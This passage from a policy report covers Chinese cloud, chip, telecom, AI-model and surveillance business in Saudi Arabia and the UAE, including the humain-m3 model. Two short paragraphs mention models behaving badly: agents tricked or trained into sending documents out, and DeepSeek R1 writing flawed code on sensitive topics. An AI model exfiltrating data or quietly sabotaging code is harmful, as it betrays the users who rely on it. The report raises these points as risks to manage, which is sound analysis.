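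The American companies' plans are much larger. Amazon Web Services (AWS) intends to spend more than $5.3 billion in Saudi Arabia and open its first region there in December 2026, according to MCIT's *LEAP 2026 Concludes with Nearly $15 Billion in Investments, Agreements* (2026). The ministry scheduled Microsoft's Saudi region for November. The published plans of Huawei, Tencent and BytePlus total about $700 million, less than a seventh of Amazon's. This comparison leaves out Alibaba and mixes different periods, but fixing either problem is unlikely to close the gap.

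TrendForce counts three cloud regions each for Amazon and Google across the Middle East and North Africa, four for Microsoft and five for Oracle. Some of these are in Israel. American companies had opened regions in the UAE, Bahrain and Qatar before the present boom. In Saudi Arabia, however, Chinese companies arrived before Amazon and Microsoft had regions there.

That timing mattered because Gulf governments want sensitive data kept in their own countries. El Kadi describes Saudi and Emirati laws that require companies to store personal data locally and set strict conditions for sending it abroad. In 2023, a Saudi bank whose data had to stay in the kingdom could use Huawei's or Alibaba's cloud, but not Amazon's cloud region in Bahrain. El Kadi argues that Chinese and American providers both adapted to these rules, and that both comply with government requests for users' data. This evidence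 suggests that local law helped Chinese clouds grow without Beijing having to impose them.

Electrical capacity would allow a better comparison, but the national totals combine all providers. Saudi data centres had 123 megawatts at the end of 2023 and the UAE's had 235, according to USCC. The Saudi total had passed 467 megawatts by early 2026, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026). For scale, Amazon's partnership with Humain could add up to 50 megawatts by 2028.

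A cloud service's brand also does not show who made the hardware it runs on. USCC names the Chinese companies Huawei, Lenovo and Inspur as equipment suppliers to data centres in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. An American cloud company usually specifies its own hardware, but a local operator may rent space to several customers and use Chinese switches, storage or cooling controls in the same building.

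### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei has tried to sell its Ascend AI processors in the Gulf, with no confirmed sales. In July 2025 it offered potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand its older 910B chip in quantities in the low thousands, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The UAE and Saudi Arabia had recently made deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips, so an order of 3,000 Ascends would have been less than 0.3% of that number.

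Huawei approached several potential buyers for its Ascend 910B AI chips, including the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. MEA Tech Watch's *Huawei Seeks to Export Ascend 910B AI Chips to Middle East* reports limited interest and no final deals. Supply was also a problem, because Huawei could not make enough of its better 910C chip and kept it for customers in China.

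Huawei also offered remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a more powerful system in China that links many Huawei chips. A Gulf customer could rent it without waiting for hardware, but would have to send its data abroad. That makes it a poor substitute for a local data centre when the law requires sensitive information to stay in the country.

Stan (2026) writes in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei still had no confirmed Ascend exports as of August 2026. Its bid in Egypt covered 2,008 chips, with a 12-month construction schedule. Stan estimates that the whole order would roughly match a few hundred top Nvidia processors. An order of that size might support some government services in an emergency, but it could not replace the tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that G42 and Humain may each buy.

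An unannounced sale of Ascend chips is possible, particularly a small one for testing, but the US warning about them in May 2025 gave buyers a reason to hesitate. There is no public sign that any Gulf government has a working reserve of these chips, which would show that it was paying to hedge its dependence on American processors.

### What G42 and Humain have promised

G42 went furthest in cutting ties with China. Besides giving up Chinese hardware, it had sold its holdings in Chinese companies by February 2024, according to USCC. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that to deepen relations with American partners "we simply cannot do much more with [previous] Chinese partners". *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology* (Soliman, 2024) describes a gradual phase-out of Chinese technology, which is more plausible for equipment than an immediate break because a company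 needs time to move its data and software to other machines.

G42 and Microsoft then signed an assurance agreement, after consulting both governments, promising to follow US and international trade and security rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. These commitments apply to G42 and its work with Microsoft, and do not require the UAE's mobile operators, e& and du, to remove any Chinese equipment.

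Humain made a narrower promise about customers as part of its agreement for US chip licences. Semafor reports that Humain will not let anyone train Chinese frontier models (the most advanced ones) on its computers, although it will offer Chinese open-source models to users. This restricts how people use the chips, but it does not remove Huawei from the Saudi networks that carry data to and from Humain's buildings.

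Alat, a Saudi state investment firm that the Public Investment Fund launched in 2024, made a $2 billion deal with Lenovo and a $200 million deal with the Chinese surveillance company Dahua. Its chief executive, Amit Midha, said Alat would unwind its Chinese investments if US officials asked, which is a weaker commitment than deciding to avoid Chinese partners.

### What a supplier can reach

US officials accuse Huawei of building backdoors, or hidden ways in, that Beijing could use (Soliman 2020, *The GCC, US-China tech war, and the next 5G storm*). They also raised Huawei's role in the UAE's 5G network during the stalled talks over F-35 fighter jets. However, a supplier can influence a network without a backdoor, because operators give suppliers some access for ordinary maintenance.

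The management system is the most powerful point of entry. An operator uses it to control thousands of base stations from one place, and the equipment supplier usually writes its software. Someone with full administrator rights can switch off cells, redirect traffic or copy the network's settings. The supplier also writes software updates, which the operator can test but may be unable to inspect line by line. When something breaks, the supplier's engineers may connect remotely to repair it.

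What an intruder could read depends on where the equipment is. Suppose someone in Riyadh uses a phone to ask a question of an AI service:

1. The phone encrypts the message for the service and adds a second layer of encryption for the radio link.
2. The base station removes the radio layer. It still cannot read the question, but it handles information such as the destination and the amount of data.
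3. The core network links the traffic to a subscriber and records roughly where the phone is.
4. The data centre removes the remaining encryption and the AI model processes the question.

Compromised equipment at the second or third step could therefore reveal who uses a service, when and from where. This information, called metadata, can be valuable even when the messages are unreadable. Ordinary phone calls and text messages are more exposed than encrypted apps because the core network can process their contents.

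A careful data centre operator treats the telecom network outside as hostile. It encrypts traffic before it leaves the building, holds the keys itself and puts the controls for its servers on a separate network. It can also buy connections from two carriers. Huawei equipment outside could then still measure or interrupt the traffic, but could not read an AI model's parameters as they passed through. These protections fail if an attacker steals an administrator's password or controls a machine inside the data centre. Replacing the hardware inside G42's facilities therefore does more to protect American chips than replacing a base station in Dubai.

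A Dutch case shows that maintenance access can become excessive. In 2010 the consultancy Capgemini examined the mobile network of KPN, a Dutch operator that used Huawei equipment and staff. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2021 that Capgemini had found that Huawei personnel could listen to calls and see which numbers the police were tapping. This access was dangerous, but the case is not evidence that Huawei used it to spy, and KPN said it had never observed Huawei taking customers' data.

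In 2019, British inspectors with unusual access to Huawei's source code reported serious flaws in its software engineering, but did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. Such flaws are still a risk, since any capable attacker can exploit them, including one with no connection to Huawei.

Huawei denies that its equipment is unsafe. Its regional president, Charles Yang, said the company had worked with more than 500 telecom providers without a major cybersecurity incident and was ready to sign security agreements with customers, according to Gulf Business. Such a record would suggest that the equipment is reliable, but successful spying would go unnoticed. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires organisations to assist intelligence work, so Huawei might have to help even if it did not want to.

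Gulf officials and operators have mostly preferred technical safeguards to a ban. Bahrain's telecommunications minister, Kamal bin Ahmed Mohammed, told Reuters in 2019 that he had no concern about Huawei as long as its technology met Bahraini standards. Etisalat helped found the Telco Security Alliance, a group of operators that share information about cyberattacks. Such measures can limit a supplier's access, but only if the operator checks what the supplier does and can refuse unsafe requests.

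### The cost of replacement

Replacing the radios is slow because crews must visit thousands of sites while keeping the network running. Much early 5G equipment relies on the 4G network to set up connections, and the two work best when they come from the same maker, so an operator that removes Huawei's 5G radios may have to replace its 4G equipment too.

British and American estimates give a rough idea of the cost of replacing Chinese equipment. In 2020 the British government gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from 5G networks. It estimated that its restrictions would cost up to £2 billion and delay the 5G roll-out by two to three years. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission calculated that carriers, most of them small, needed $4.98 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion and did not authorise the rest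 until December 2024, which held up the work.

Avoiding Huawei would add less to a Gulf operator's costs if it waited until it needed new radios anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operator has 5,000 sites with Huawei radios, new equipment costs $150,000 a site, and its crews can convert 100 sites a month. Replacing the radios early would cost $750 million and take 50 months. But radios eventually wear out or become obsolete, and much of the Gulf's first 5G equipment dates from 2019. If the operator waited until then to replace its radios, and Huawei's cost 30% less than a rival's, choosing the rival would add $45,000 a site, or $225 million in all.

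Germany found a cheaper compromise in 2024. Its operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace the two companies' management software in their radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. They can keep many of the Chinese antennas. A Gulf government that wanted to satisfy Washington without rebuilding every tower could take the same approach, which would deal with the most powerful points of access first.

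Gulf governments have shown little sign of wanting even that. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) found that Chinese infrastructure was still in use as the region's AI companies turned to American chips. Huawei was the headline sponsor of Doha's main mobile industry conference in November 2026, according to Gulf Times' *Huawei highlights AI-powered innovation, next-generation connectivity and strategic partnerships at MWC26 Doha* (2026).

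## What do Chinese AI companies do in Saudi Arabia and the UAE?

Chinese companies supply Saudi Arabia and the UAE with AI models and driverless taxis, and Gulf state funds own shares in several of those companies. Many of the announced deals are memoranda of understanding, statements of intent that rarely oblige anyone to spend money. Models have spread easily because a customer can download one in a few hours. The most ambitious model is humain-m3, an Arabic model that Humain ordered from MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, and unveiled on 3 September 2026 at LEAP, Riyadh's annual technology fair.

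### humain-m3

MiniMax launched the original model, M3, on 1 June 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. M3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, or weights, and run it on their own computers. It has 428 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks, so M3 costs much less to run than its size suggests.

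humain-m3 is M3 after further training on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. The Chinese technology columnist 黄 (Huang Xiaoyi, 2026), in *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特，中国开源模型拿下“国家级大客户”*, explains why a general model needs this. People in the region mix standard Arabic with local dialects, English words and Latin letters, and they refer to religious and legal ideas that general models often miss. Dou, in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*, calls humain-m3 the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic. That is wrong, since Humain already had its own Arabic family, ALLaM, and developers in the UAE and Qatar had released others.

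Humain published scores on seven public Arabic tests. According to 黄, humain-m3 came first on five and averaged 89.37%, against 87.34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 87.30% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The original M3 averaged about 80.3%, so the Arabic training added nine points. The questions are available online, and if the new training text included some of them, both the gain and the lead are inflated. Humain also chose which tests and rivals to include, and both American companies have since released stronger models.

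The nearest independent comparison is *HELM Arabic* (2025), a ranking by Stanford University's research centre CRFM that covers six of the same seven tests. Arabic.AI's LLM-X scored highest, and the best open-weight model was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, with a mean of 0.786 out of 1. These scores aren't directly comparable with Humain's because Stanford switched off the models' extended reasoning. But the ranking helps explain Humain's choice, since the best downloadable model to build on for Arabic was already Chinese nine months before humain-m3.

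Humain offers the model as a research preview on Humain Node, its developer platform. The company planned to publish the weights in October 2026, after completing safety training, but no clear public sign of the release had appeared by early December.

### Who trained it, and where

Humain's announcement, which GDN Online published, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax". The headline of HUMAIN's (2026) official release credits MiniMax with developing it. 黄 gives local teams a larger role, describing them as adding data and training to a Chinese base. The companies' own wording is better evidence, and it suggests that MiniMax did most of the work.

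Humain has not disclosed where the training ran, whose chips it used or how many of the engineers were its own. The size of the job does not narrow the possibilities much. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token:

6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

A thousand Nvidia A100s, each running at 30% of its top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, would finish the training run in about 17 days. This estimate leaves out experiments, failed runs and safety training. MiniMax could plausibly have found that much computing power in China, in a rented data centre abroad or at Humain.

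Where the model was trained matters because each possibility raises a different problem. If MiniMax trained it in China, the company used no Gulf chips, but any text that Humain contributed went to China. If MiniMax engineers trained it on Humain's Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia, a company headquartered in Shanghai used processors that Washington had licensed for a Saudi buyer. US officials would then have to decide whether the licence and the rule on companies headquartered in China allowed this.

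Humain promised Washington that nobody would train Chinese frontier models on its computers. It is unclear whether that promise covers humain-m3, which Humain calls a frontier model. A Chinese company developed it, but a Saudi company ordered it for Arabic speakers, and neither government has published a definition of a Chinese frontier model. If humain-m3 was trained elsewhere, Humain could settle the matter by saying so.

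The make-up of the team also affects what Saudi Arabia gained. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the Chinese technology analyst Chen Jing as saying that the Saudi partner receives digital infrastructure it can control and upgrade. Humain has the weights, so it does control its copy of the model. But upgrading that copy takes people who know how MiniMax built it, and if they all work in Shanghai, Humain will have to go back to MiniMax for the next model.

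### DeepSeek and Qwen

Other Gulf organisations had already adopted Chinese models without ordering them from the developer. At the LEAP conference in February 2025, Saudi Aramco's digital subsidiary announced that it had installed DeepSeek in its Dammam data centre. This is a working system rather than a memorandum, although its scale is unclear. The same data centre also housed a large cluster of chips from Groq, an American company.

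In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi AI university released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. G42's earlier break with China evidently did not cover downloadable models. The next version, released in January 2026, used a base model that the university had trained itself. A Gulf developer with enough researchers can therefore replace a Chinese base model with its own within months.

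### Joint ventures, shareholdings and robotaxis

The other Chinese AI projects in the two countries differ widely in how far they have progressed.

| Project | Date and size | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime base in Abu Dhabi | Announced in 2019 as a regional research headquarters | Regional office |
| SenseTime joint venture in Saudi Arabia | September 2022; 776 million riyals ($207 million) | Operating company |
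| Pony.ai shares, bought by the Saudi project NEOM | October 2023; $100 million | Investment completed |
| Zhipu shares, bought by Aramco's venture fund Prosperity7 | 2024; minority part of a round of about $400 million | Investment completed |
| MiniMax shares, bought by the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | January 2026; part of a $620 million share offering | Investment completed |
| Lenovo factory in Riyadh | 2024 agreement, part of the $2 billion Alat deal | Construction began in February 2025 |
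| WeRide robotaxis in Abu Dhabi | Trials from 2021; about 100 cars by late 2025 | Paid rides with nobody at the wheel from November 2025 |
| WeRide robotaxis in Riyadh | Permit in July 2025 | Public rides with an operator on board from October 2025 |
| Baidu robotaxis in Dubai | March 2025 agreement; target of 1,000 cars by 2028 | Permit for driverless tests in January 2026 |
| Pony.ai robotaxis in Dubai | 2025 agreement | Test permit in September 2025 |

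SenseTime, which began in facial recognition, is the most politically sensitive company in the table. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in October 2019, and the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it in December 2021. Nine months later, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, a state firm owned by the Public Investment Fund, agreed to finance the joint venture. Riyadh therefore knew of both measures when it signed. By contrast, Prosperity7 bought its shares in Zhipu, a Beijing model developer, before the Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025.

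The shareholdings are small and bring no control, but they can be profitable. According to Dou, MiniMax shares closed at HK$361.40 the day after Humain's announcement, more than twice their offering price of HK$165. Any shares the Abu Dhabi fund still held had gained accordingly.

The robotaxis are the most visible Chinese AI in the Gulf. After delivery, WeRide and Baidu keep updating the driving software, and their remote staff help cars that get stuck. The cars also record detailed images of the streets. WeRide's newer vehicles use Nvidia chips, so this business also depends on American hardware. The figures in the table predate the war of February 2026, and the fleet targets may have slipped since.

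### How a Chinese model runs on American chips

A downloaded language model needs no such contact with its developer. Suppose a Riyadh data centre wants to offer M3 to Saudi companies:

1. Its staff download the weights. At two bytes for each of 428 billion parameters, the files come to about 856 gigabytes.
2. They load the weights into servers. MiniMax lists a Dell machine with Nvidia H200 chips as compatible. It holds eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in all, so M3 fits on one server.
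3. A customer sends a question, and a separate program, usually also free to download, turns it into numbers and multiplies them by the weights.
4. The program turns the result back into text and returns it to the customer.

None of these steps after the download involves a computer in China. The weights are a list of numbers and cannot open a network connection, and the server would keep answering questions if it were disconnected from the internet. A customer who used MiniMax's own online service would instead send every question to computers that MiniMax controls. Running Chinese models on American hardware is ordinary enough that Nvidia itself offers M3 to developers around the world on a trial service, according to NVIDIA's *minimaxai / minimax-m3* (2026).

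Data can still leak in two ways. First, MiniMax instructs users to turn on an option that runs code supplied with the model. Unlike weights, this code can open a connection. A careful operator reads the code, keeps a fixed copy and blocks outgoing traffic. Second, data can leak through agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. An agent could send out a document because an attacker had tricked it or because it had been trained to do so. Limiting what the agent can contact reduces both risks, whoever made the model.

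### What Humain still needs from MiniMax

MiniMax's licence for M3 is more restrictive than the term "open" suggests. Anyone who sells a product that uses M3 or a modified version must display the words "Built with MiniMax M3", and needs MiniMax's written permission in advance if the product earns more than $20 million a year. The licence also forbids military use. Humain intends to release humain-m3, Saudi Arabia's flagship Arabic model, under MiniMax's community licence. If the terms stay the same, a Saudi start-up that built a product on humain-m3 would need the Shanghai company's permission to keep selling it once it earned more than $20 million a year. Humain, as the paying customer, may have negotiated wider rights for itself.

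MiniMax would have to enforce these terms in court, since it cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's server. It probably has more influence over future versions, because a downloaded model never improves on its own and MiniMax could keep its next one closed or charge more for it. 黄 points out that a customer who changes base models must repeat the testing and training and adjust the deployment. According to the column, this is good for Chinese developers, who could earn money from adaptation and long-term support as well as from token sales.

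Humain presents its platform as a way around such dependence. Middle East AI News (2026) describes a plan to make models interchangeable without changing the underlying computing, data and security arrangements, and lists other Humain agreements with Mistral of France, Cohere of Canada and Microsoft. Changing models should be fairly easy for an ordinary chatbot, but to replace humain-m3, Humain would need to repeat the Arabic training on another base model. By the estimate above, computing would not be the main obstacle. Humain would need the Arabic training text and people who could use it, and it has not said whether it has kept the text.

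Training also affects a model's behavior in ways a buyer may not notice. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike tested the downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 model and found that it wrote code with serious security flaws up to 50% more often when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. An engineer who had tested R1 only on neutral requests would have missed the problem. Further training in Arabic might weaken such effects in humain-m3 or leave them unchanged, and outside researchers could examine this much better once they had the weights.

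### The argument over choice

American critics see this as a strategic problem. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a cycle in which low prices and open weights bring Chinese models more users, whose work improves the models and attracts still more users. Alibaba's Qwen family already had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* names MiniMax among the companies whose models lead worldwide usage rankings. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on what it calls China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights".

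Luong's warning is about the whole world, but it fits humain-m3 better than Aramco's use of DeepSeek, because a private download gives the developer almost nothing. The humain-m3 commission gives MiniMax a prestigious customer, presumably a fee, and experience in a language where it was weaker. Any start-ups that adopt the model will also be working with MiniMax's design.

Elizabeth Dent writes in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* that Beijing could gain access through contractors, cloud customers or connected software without obtaining restricted chips, and perhaps without the Gulf partner's knowledge. She thinks Saudi Arabia will find it harder to show that its data centres are secure while it works with companies from both countries. Her concern applies to humain-m3 if MiniMax staff had accounts on Humain's machines, but hardly applies to a model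 that Saudi engineers downloaded and ran behind a firewall.

Gulf governments have a recent reason to want alternatives. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic shut off its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A Saudi hospital that relied on Fable 5 would have suddenly lost access to it, but could have kept using a copy of M3 hosted in Riyadh.

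Many other governments are making similar plans. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, counted 184 government-backed projects to build national AI in 67 countries, according to 黄. The number of these projects that train an open-weight base model on local data had more than doubled since the end of 2024. MiniMax's part in humain-m3 casts doubt on The Week's suggestion that cheap Chinese models give Gulf states AI without geopolitical entanglements.

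The Fable 5 episode is a reason to use open-weight models, whether Chinese or American, because they keep working once a Gulf company has downloaded them. Chinese developers have an advantage because most of them publish their weights and, as Luong finds, they charge far less than their foreign competitors for the use of high-end models. The lower charges matter less to a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, since it pays mainly for hardware and electricity. A Gulf company whose chip supply depends on Washington therefore has good reason to choose an American open-weight model when one does the job about as well.

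## Where do Gulf cities use Chinese surveillance technology?

Dubai has bought thousands of cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese company that is the world's largest supplier of surveillance products. Huawei has helped the Saudi government build safe-city systems, which are networks of cameras, sensors and analysis software that police or a city use for surveillance. American, Israeli, Japanese and European companies sell to the same customers. The best-known cases of Gulf governments spying on their critics involve hacked phones rather than Chinese cameras.

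### From camera to police alert

Suppose a man wanted by the Dubai police walks into a metro station:

1. A camera films him and sends the video to a control centre. Cameras are the main business of Hikvision and its Chinese rival Dahua.
2. Software finds his face in the picture and turns its features into a list of numbers. Some cameras do this themselves.
3. The software compares those numbers with the ones stored for wanted people and flags a possible match if they are close enough. SenseTime and Japan's NEC sell such software, and Hikvision builds it into its cameras.
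4. An officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether to send a patrol. Huawei sells the command platforms that bring video, data and dispatch together.

Number plates are easier, because the software only has to read the characters and look them up. Police can also search old recordings. At a 2019 conference in Dubai that BuzzFeed News attended, the Israeli firm BriefCam searched a shopping mall's video for women in red dresses. SenseTime showed software that marked people who loitered and crowds that became disorderly.

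Even accurate software raises many false alarms, because few of the people who pass a camera are wanted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cameras scan 500,000 faces a day, that 20 belong to wanted people and that the software recognises 18 of them. If it wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the others, officers receive about 100 false alerts and 18 true ones. About 85% of the alerts are then wrong, which is why much depends on the officer in step 4. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, cites US government tests in which the failure rate for database searches fell to 0.2%, and a British review that found an error rate of 81% in the London police's system. He attributes such gaps to bad weather and blurred pictures, but the rarity of wanted people could produce a similar gap.

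### What Gulf cities have bought

Gulf police forces rarely name their suppliers, so the evidence is uneven. BuzzFeed News examined hundreds of Dubai's procurement and regulatory documents. Hikvision published an account of its work for the property developer AQAAR in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, and the trade site Biometric Update described the project's stages. *Hikvision and alfanar Forge Alliance for Local Manufacturing in Riyadh* (Marshad, 2024), an article on a Saudi government programme's website, covered a new factory, and Dahua (2024) announced another.

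| Place | Chinese supplier and project | Date and scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Hikvision cameras | By 2019; thousands | Reported by the press (BuzzFeed News) |
| Dubai | SenseTime face recognition for the smart-city authority | Talks in 2018 and 2019 | Authority confirmed a meeting; no contract known |
| Ajman | Hikvision cameras for AQAAR's buildings | 2020; tens of thousands of cameras for about 120,000 people | Confirmed by supplier and customer; face recognition only planned |
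| Saudi cities | Huawei safe-city systems | By 2019; scale unknown | Reported (Feldstein) |
| Saudi cities | Huawei memorandum covering AI and city infrastructure | December 2022 | Announced only (El Kadi) |
| Riyadh | Hikvision camera factory with alfanar, a Saudi industrial group | Launched in May 2024 | Confirmed on a government site (Marshad) |
| Saudi Arabia | Dahua factory with the state firm Alat | February 2024; $200 million | Announced only (Dahua) |

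The factories show that the Saudi state wants cameras made locally, but not where any have been installed. Before the alfanar deal, the state's procurement authority had discussed local production with several camera makers, including Hikvision. Both projects went ahead even though the US Commerce Department had put Hikvision and Dahua on the Entity List in October 2019. SenseTime's Saudi joint venture had also gone ahead despite American restrictions.

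Dubai's main surveillance system is Oyoon, Arabic for "eyes", which the police launched in 2018. *UAE AI Surveillance Model Moves from Cameras to Command Intelligence* (2026), published by the security trade fair company Milipol, reports that it has tens of thousands of cameras, including more than 5,000 on the metro. It is not clear how many are Hikvision's. The police had also sought face-matching software from NEC and a voice-recognition program from Nuance, an American company. Dubai requires private camera systems to connect to a platform called VideoGuard, which the police can access. A hotel that buys cheap Chinese cameras may therefore be extending police surveillance, although no police contract would show it.

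Abu Dhabi's equivalent, Falcon Eye, has more than 45,000 sensors, and Milipol identifies the American company FLIR as the supplier of the system's central video software. Riyadh's city government has put more than 1,600 AI cameras in parks and squares to detect "unsafe or irregular behavior", according to Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf*. It is unclear who made the cameras.

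### Counting suppliers across countries

For the smaller Gulf states, the main public evidence is the index that Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment in 2019. He searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries, graded the sources by reliability, and recorded whether each government used safe-city systems, facial recognition or data-driven policing. He found at least one of these in 75 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 of them and American companies 32. These are the companies he lists for the Gulf:

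| State | Chinese companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Hikvision, Huawei | BriefCam, Gatekeeper, Hugslock, IBM, NEC |
| UAE | Hikvision, Huawei | BAE, BriefCam, IBM, NEC |
| Bahrain | Dahua | None listed |
| Oman | Huawei | BAE, Idemia |
| Qatar | None listed | BAE, Orange |
| Kuwait | Not in the index | Not in the index |

An entry means that Feldstein found evidence of a supplier. It does not show how much the supplier sold or whether the equipment is still in use. Companies that advertise their work, such as Huawei, are easier to find. Kuwait's absence is also weak evidence, because economists who later built a larger dataset found an American company's announcement of a surveillance deal there.

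*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the camera-testing trade publication IPVM, found more serious problems. Some of Feldstein's sources described ordinary cameras with no AI, and he probably understated Hikvision's reach, because the company was already selling AI cameras in nearly every country. IBM had stopped developing its video analytics product by the time the index came out. Feldstein accepted some of the corrections and changed his data. The index's Gulf rows are a fair guide to which companies were active there, but not to their market share.

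The *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) records public AI surveillance in 97 of 179 countries. It leaves out private places such as malls. That makes sense in most countries, but the index misses a good deal in Dubai, where the police can access private cameras through VideoGuard.

Companies from different countries tend to sell different parts of a surveillance system. Chinese firms are strongest in cameras and complete safe-city packages. BriefCam and NEC sell analysis software, and Britain's BAE has sold Saudi Arabia mass-surveillance systems, according to Feldstein. Israel's NSO Group makes the Pegasus spyware, which takes over an individual's phone. An Emirati firm developed ToTok, a messaging app that a 2019 *New York Times* investigation identified as a spying tool. A Gulf government can assemble a complete system from these suppliers without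 buying anything Chinese, though it would probably pay more for the cameras.

### Repression by Gulf governments

There is strong evidence that Saudi Arabia and the UAE use surveillance against their critics, though neither of the following cases depended on Chinese street cameras. In 2018 a UAE court sentenced the human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison over social media posts, and a mass trial later added fifteen years. The Arab Center reports that the evidence in that trial came from his emails and WhatsApp messages. In the Saudi case, it says Pegasus spyware reportedly infected the phones of people close to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi shortly before Saudi agents killed him in 2018.

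Cameras could still make repression easier. Software that detects a gathering crowd can help the police reach a protest before it grows, and face matching can identify the people who attended. The Dubai police said they were building Oyoon with several government bodies, including the State Security Agency. Saudi Arabia's 2023 AI ethics principles generally prohibit mass surveillance, but the Arab Center notes that they are not legally binding. The human rights group ECDHR reports in *The Gulf’s Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance* that no law in the UAE governs the use of AI in criminal proceedings and that no independent body audits the systems. Facial recognition makes more mistakes with darker-skinned people, especially women, and migrant workers whom it wrongly flags have little chance of contesting the result.

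Officials justify the systems as a public safety measure. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI, said in 2019 that the country had "no ambition to do this for the sake of surveillance" and wanted to be the safest place on earth. Dubai's police credited Oyoon with helping to arrest 319 suspects in 2018, and also use it to find stolen cars and reduce road accidents. Saudi Arabia has used cameras and wristbands to manage crowds at the Hajj, where crushes have killed many pilgrims.

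These are real benefits, but the arrest figure does not show how many of the 319 the police would have caught anyway, or how many people the system flagged by mistake. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Police Awarded ISO Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management System* reports that the force's AI department met an international standard in 2025. The standard covers how an organisation manages AI, so certification gives some assurance about the department's procedures but very little about whether a particular use of face recognition is justified.

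### Access from China

The evidence that Chinese companies or officials have taken data from Gulf cameras is much weaker. If a camera sends its video to a recorder in the same building, the maker could see it only through a cloud account or the kind of update and maintenance access that telecom suppliers have. Besides the 2017 intelligence law, China has a 2015 security law that, according to Feldstein, requires companies to open their networks and hand over encryption keys on request. Huawei has said it would refuse to hand over user data.

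Outside the Gulf, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. The technicians were working for the host governments, so the case is better evidence of help with repression than of spying for Beijing. In another case that Feldstein describes, Serbian police willingly sent pictures of a hit-and-run suspect to police in China, who arrested him within three days. No comparable case has come to light in the Gulf, where the concern is about what suppliers could do.

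There is better evidence of Iranian attempts to break into Gulf cameras. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026), from an Israeli security company, recorded a surge of attempts in the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait from 28 February 2026, the day the war began. The attackers targeted only Hikvision and Dahua products, using known flaws. The makers had already fixed all the flaws, one of which dated from 2017, so owners could have protected themselves by updating their cameras and taking them off the public internet. Check Point attributed the attempts to several groups linked to Iran but did not show how many succeeded in the Gulf.

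### Exposure of American personnel

American troops and contractors live and travel outside their bases in several Gulf states. Someone with access to a city's number-plate cameras could look for cars that regularly leave a base, track them to homes or hotels and work out when a unit changes shifts. They could use face recognition to track people on foot in the same way. This information would be useful to China, and Iran would have a more urgent use for it in wartime.

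Check Point thinks Iran uses hacked cameras to assess missile damage and perhaps to choose targets. In June 2025, Iranian hackers reportedly took over a street camera facing Israel's Weizmann Institute just before a missile hit the institute. Check Point saw attempts to hack cameras in Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait, which all host major US bases. But it published no evidence that anyone had used a Gulf camera to follow Americans, so this danger is plausible but unproven.

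Replacing Chinese equipment would mainly reduce the chance of access through the supplier, which matters most near bases and embassies. Other risks would remain, because badly maintained cameras from any maker can be hacked, and a Gulf police force could itself monitor Americans with equipment from FLIR.

### Would surveillance be lighter without Chinese suppliers?

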